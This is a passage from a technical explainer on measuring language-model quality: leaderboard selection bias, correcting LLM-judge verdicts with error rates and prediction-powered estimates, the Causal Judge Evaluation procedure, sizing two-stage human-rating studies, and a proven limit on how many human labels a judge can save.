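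Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every tested variant's score and limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena proposed that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. New votes remove the winner's curse, the upward bias from picking the highest of several noisy scores, but they can't correct for a model that suits the arena's voters better than its future users. A developer who sends five candidates to private raters and reports the best result also inflates the score, on a smaller scale.

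### Correcting for a judge's error rates

Even a well-designed human evaluation is usually too small to detect a two-point difference. A developer can add precision by having an LLM judge score thousands of responses, then correcting the judge's scores using a smaller calibration sample scored by both humans and the judge. All such corrections depend on the human ratings being right, so if raters approve 48% of wrong programs, the corrected score will include that error.

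The oldest method applies to verdicts of pass or fail. It needs two error rates from the calibration sample. Sensitivity, se, is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and specificity, sp, is the share of bad responses that it fails. If the true share of good responses is θ, the judge's pass rate q combines good responses that it rightly passed and bad ones that it wrongly passed:

q = se · θ + (1 − sp)(1 − θ)

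Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

If the judge passes 60% of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.70, the corrected share of good responses is 0.30 / 0.55, or 54.5%. The judge overestimated the model by 5.5 percentage points because it passed more bad responses than it failed good ones.

The division also magnifies errors. With 5,000 verdicts and a calibration sample of 100 good and 100 bad responses, the corrected share has a standard error of about 5.3 points, mostly from uncertainty about the two error rates. If those 200 responses were a random sample from the same model, ignoring the judge and averaging their human labels would give a smaller standard error of 3.5 points. The correction is even less precise for a lenient judge. If a judge passes 96% of correct answers and 75% of incorrect ones, the denominator is 0.21, which magnifies any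 error in the pass rate almost fivefold.

The error-rate correction is more useful when the labels come from an earlier model, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many responses are good. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. When they changed the share of wins in the calibration sample to 30% or 70%, compared with about 51% in the test set, the error-rate correction was off by less than 0.7 points. Their own method, which corrects the judge's continuous scores, was off by 14 points. When the shares matched, their method was more precise, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, compared with 13.5 for the error-rate correction.

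But the error rates can change with the kind of mistake a model makes. If the new model's mistakes are more persuasive and specificity falls to 0.60, the same 60% pass rate means only 44.4% of its responses are good. A developer who used the old rates would overestimate the share of good responses by ten points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of the correction that lets the error rates differ between kinds of output, but it requires enough labeled examples of each kind.

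### Adding the average difference

A simpler correction works with any score. The judge scores N responses, and people rate a random sample of n. If f is the judge's score for a response and y the human rating, the estimate is

θ̂ = (average of f over the N responses) + (average of y − f over the n responses)

The first average includes the judge's bias, and the second measures that bias and removes it. On average, the f terms cancel and leave the mean human rating, however bad the judge is. Statisticians call this a prediction-powered estimate. If the two sets of responses are separate, their errors are independent and the variances add:

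Var(θ̂) = Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

The first term becomes small when the judge scores thousands of responses. The second term depends on how much the judge's errors vary from one response to the next, so a constant error does not increase it.

Suppose a judge gives the new version a win rate of 58% over 5,000 comparisons. In a separate sample of 400, raters agree with the judge on 340. The judge picked the new version and the rater the old one in 38 cases, and the reverse happened in 22. The raters' win rate therefore differs from the judge's by (22 − 38) / 400, or −4 points, so the corrected win rate is 54%. Its variance is 0.244 / 5,000 + 0.148 / 400, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points. The 400 human ratings alone would have given a standard error of 2.5 points, and matching the combined estimate's precision would take about 600 of them.

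This is a fairly small gain for a judge that agrees with raters 85% of the time. With agreement below 75%, the plain formula is worse than using the human ratings alone, because the differences vary more than the ratings do. The remedy is to multiply the judge's scores by a weight λ in both averages. When N is large, the best weight is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, and the variance is then close to

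Var(y) · (1 − R²) / n

where R is the correlation between the human and automatic scores. A useless judge gets a weight of zero and does no harm. The table shows how many human comparisons could replace 780 if the judge also scores 10,000 comparisons, including the ones that people rate. It assumes two evenly matched models and no ties.

| Item-level agreement | R² | Human comparisons, plain estimate | Human comparisons, weighted estimate |
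|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.09 | 1,059 | 715 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 780 | 597 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 483 | 414 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 166 | 158 |

When automatic raters agree with humans 65% of the time, as AlpacaFarm's simulated raters do, even the weighted estimate saves only 8% of the human work. A high system-level correlation doesn't increase this saving, because it depends on agreement about individual responses.

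The outputs that people rate must be a random sample from the models under comparison. If the developer wants people to rate more of the difficult cases, the developer must weight each rating by the inverse of the case's probability of selection. If raters choose whatever looks suspicious, the correction to the automatic scores will be biased.

Several judges together may predict human ratings better than one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tests whether a panel should keep only its most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, Li used half the labelled pairs to learn how far to trust each of 174 reward models, then tested the combined predictions on the other half. The full panel had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five (lower values mean better probabilities). Weak judges helped because their disagreement marked uncertain cases, and even a judge that is usually wrong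 is useful once its verdicts are reversed. But Li learned from more than 900 labelled pairs, more than many developers will have.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan combine these ideas in a procedure for ranking several policies. A cheap judge scores every response, and a small sample also gets expensive labels. The procedure uses that sample to fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected labels and can account for response length. It then averages the converted scores for each policy and adds the average difference between the labels and the converted scores in the sample. It refits the curve on many random resamples of the data so that the margins of error include uncertainty about the curve.

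The procedure was tested on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. With labels for 5% of the responses, it ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly. The average over all sample sizes and label shares was 94%.

The "true" labels were scores from GPT-5, not human ratings, and the judge was the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap OpenAI model can predict an expensive one's scores, but people may disagree with GPT-4.1 nano in ways that GPT-5 doesn't. The ranking task was also fairly easy, because one policy gave deliberately unhelpful answers and appeared in four of the ten pairs. Even uncalibrated judge scores ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly on average.

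Calibration made much more difference to the scores themselves, cutting the typical error from 8.3 points to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Confidence intervals calculated from the raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, because they accounted for sampling noise but not the judge's bias. With the full procedure, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

A curve fitted to one policy's responses may not suit another's. The developer therefore audits each new policy by labeling 50 to 200 of its responses and testing whether the average difference between label and converted score is zero. The unhelpful policy failed this test because its converted scores were 31 points too high. In a separate experiment on code, GPT-4o-mini overestimated its own programs by 6.5 points. A small audit can detect errors this large, but not the one- or two-point bias that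 could reverse the order of two similar checkpoints.

The audits also add to the cost. Landesberg and Narayan report that the procedure is 14 times cheaper than labelling everything when a label costs 16 times as much as a judge's score. That figure is consistent with a total of about 250 labels, all for one policy. Auditing the other four policies would add 200 to 800 labels, making the procedure only 9 to 12 times cheaper.

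### Planning a two-stage study

Kim's paper from May 2026 turns the same estimate into a plan for a study, in which an LLM judge first rates all N items and people then rate a random sample of n. Let n* be the number of human ratings that a study without a judge would need. The two-stage study is equally precise if

n = (1 − R²) / ( 1/n* − R²/N )

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and 2,000 automatic ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. Adding more automatic ratings hardly helps after that, because the number of human ratings needed, n, can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

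An R² of 0.7 is optimistic because it requires a correlation of 0.84, while GPT-5's scores in Landesberg's best-of-n study had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. A correlation of 0.47 gives an R² of 0.22, and the study then needs 160 human ratings instead of 65. A developer who planned for 0.7 and stopped at 65 would get only the precision of about 83 human ratings without automatic scores. R² should therefore come from a pilot study on similar material, and it is safer to plan for the low end of its margin of error.

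Kim also shows how to divide the human ratings when the judge is better at some kinds of item than others. In one example, 500 items have an R² of 0.8 and another 500 have an R² of 0.3. The best plan has people rate 33 of the first group and 61 of the second, a total of 94. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 ratings for the same precision, which is only slightly more. A bad division, with 150 ratings from the first group and 45 from the second, would also reach that precision but take 195.

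### A limit on the savings

The judge's accuracy limits how many labels any of these methods can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. The judge's mistakes do the least damage if it fails all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones. Every answer it passes is then correct, and half of the answers it fails are wrong. Without the verdicts, the variance of a label is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With them, only the 200 failed answers are uncertain, each with a variance of 0.25, so the average variance is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. The number of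 labels needed falls in the same proportion, to 56% of what it was.

For a model that is right with probability p, where p is more than one half, the same calculation gives a minimum share of

1 / (2p)

This is 83% for a model that is right 60% of the time, and it approaches 50% as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. Real judges save less because their mistakes are distributed less favorably.

The limit applies to answers that are right or wrong, and it matters most when a new model is stronger than any available judge. It no longer applies if the judge is more accurate than the model, which is possible when the judge has a reference answer or the result of running the code. Without such help, a developer who would need 780 labels should plan to collect at least 390 from people, however many verdicts the judge provides.
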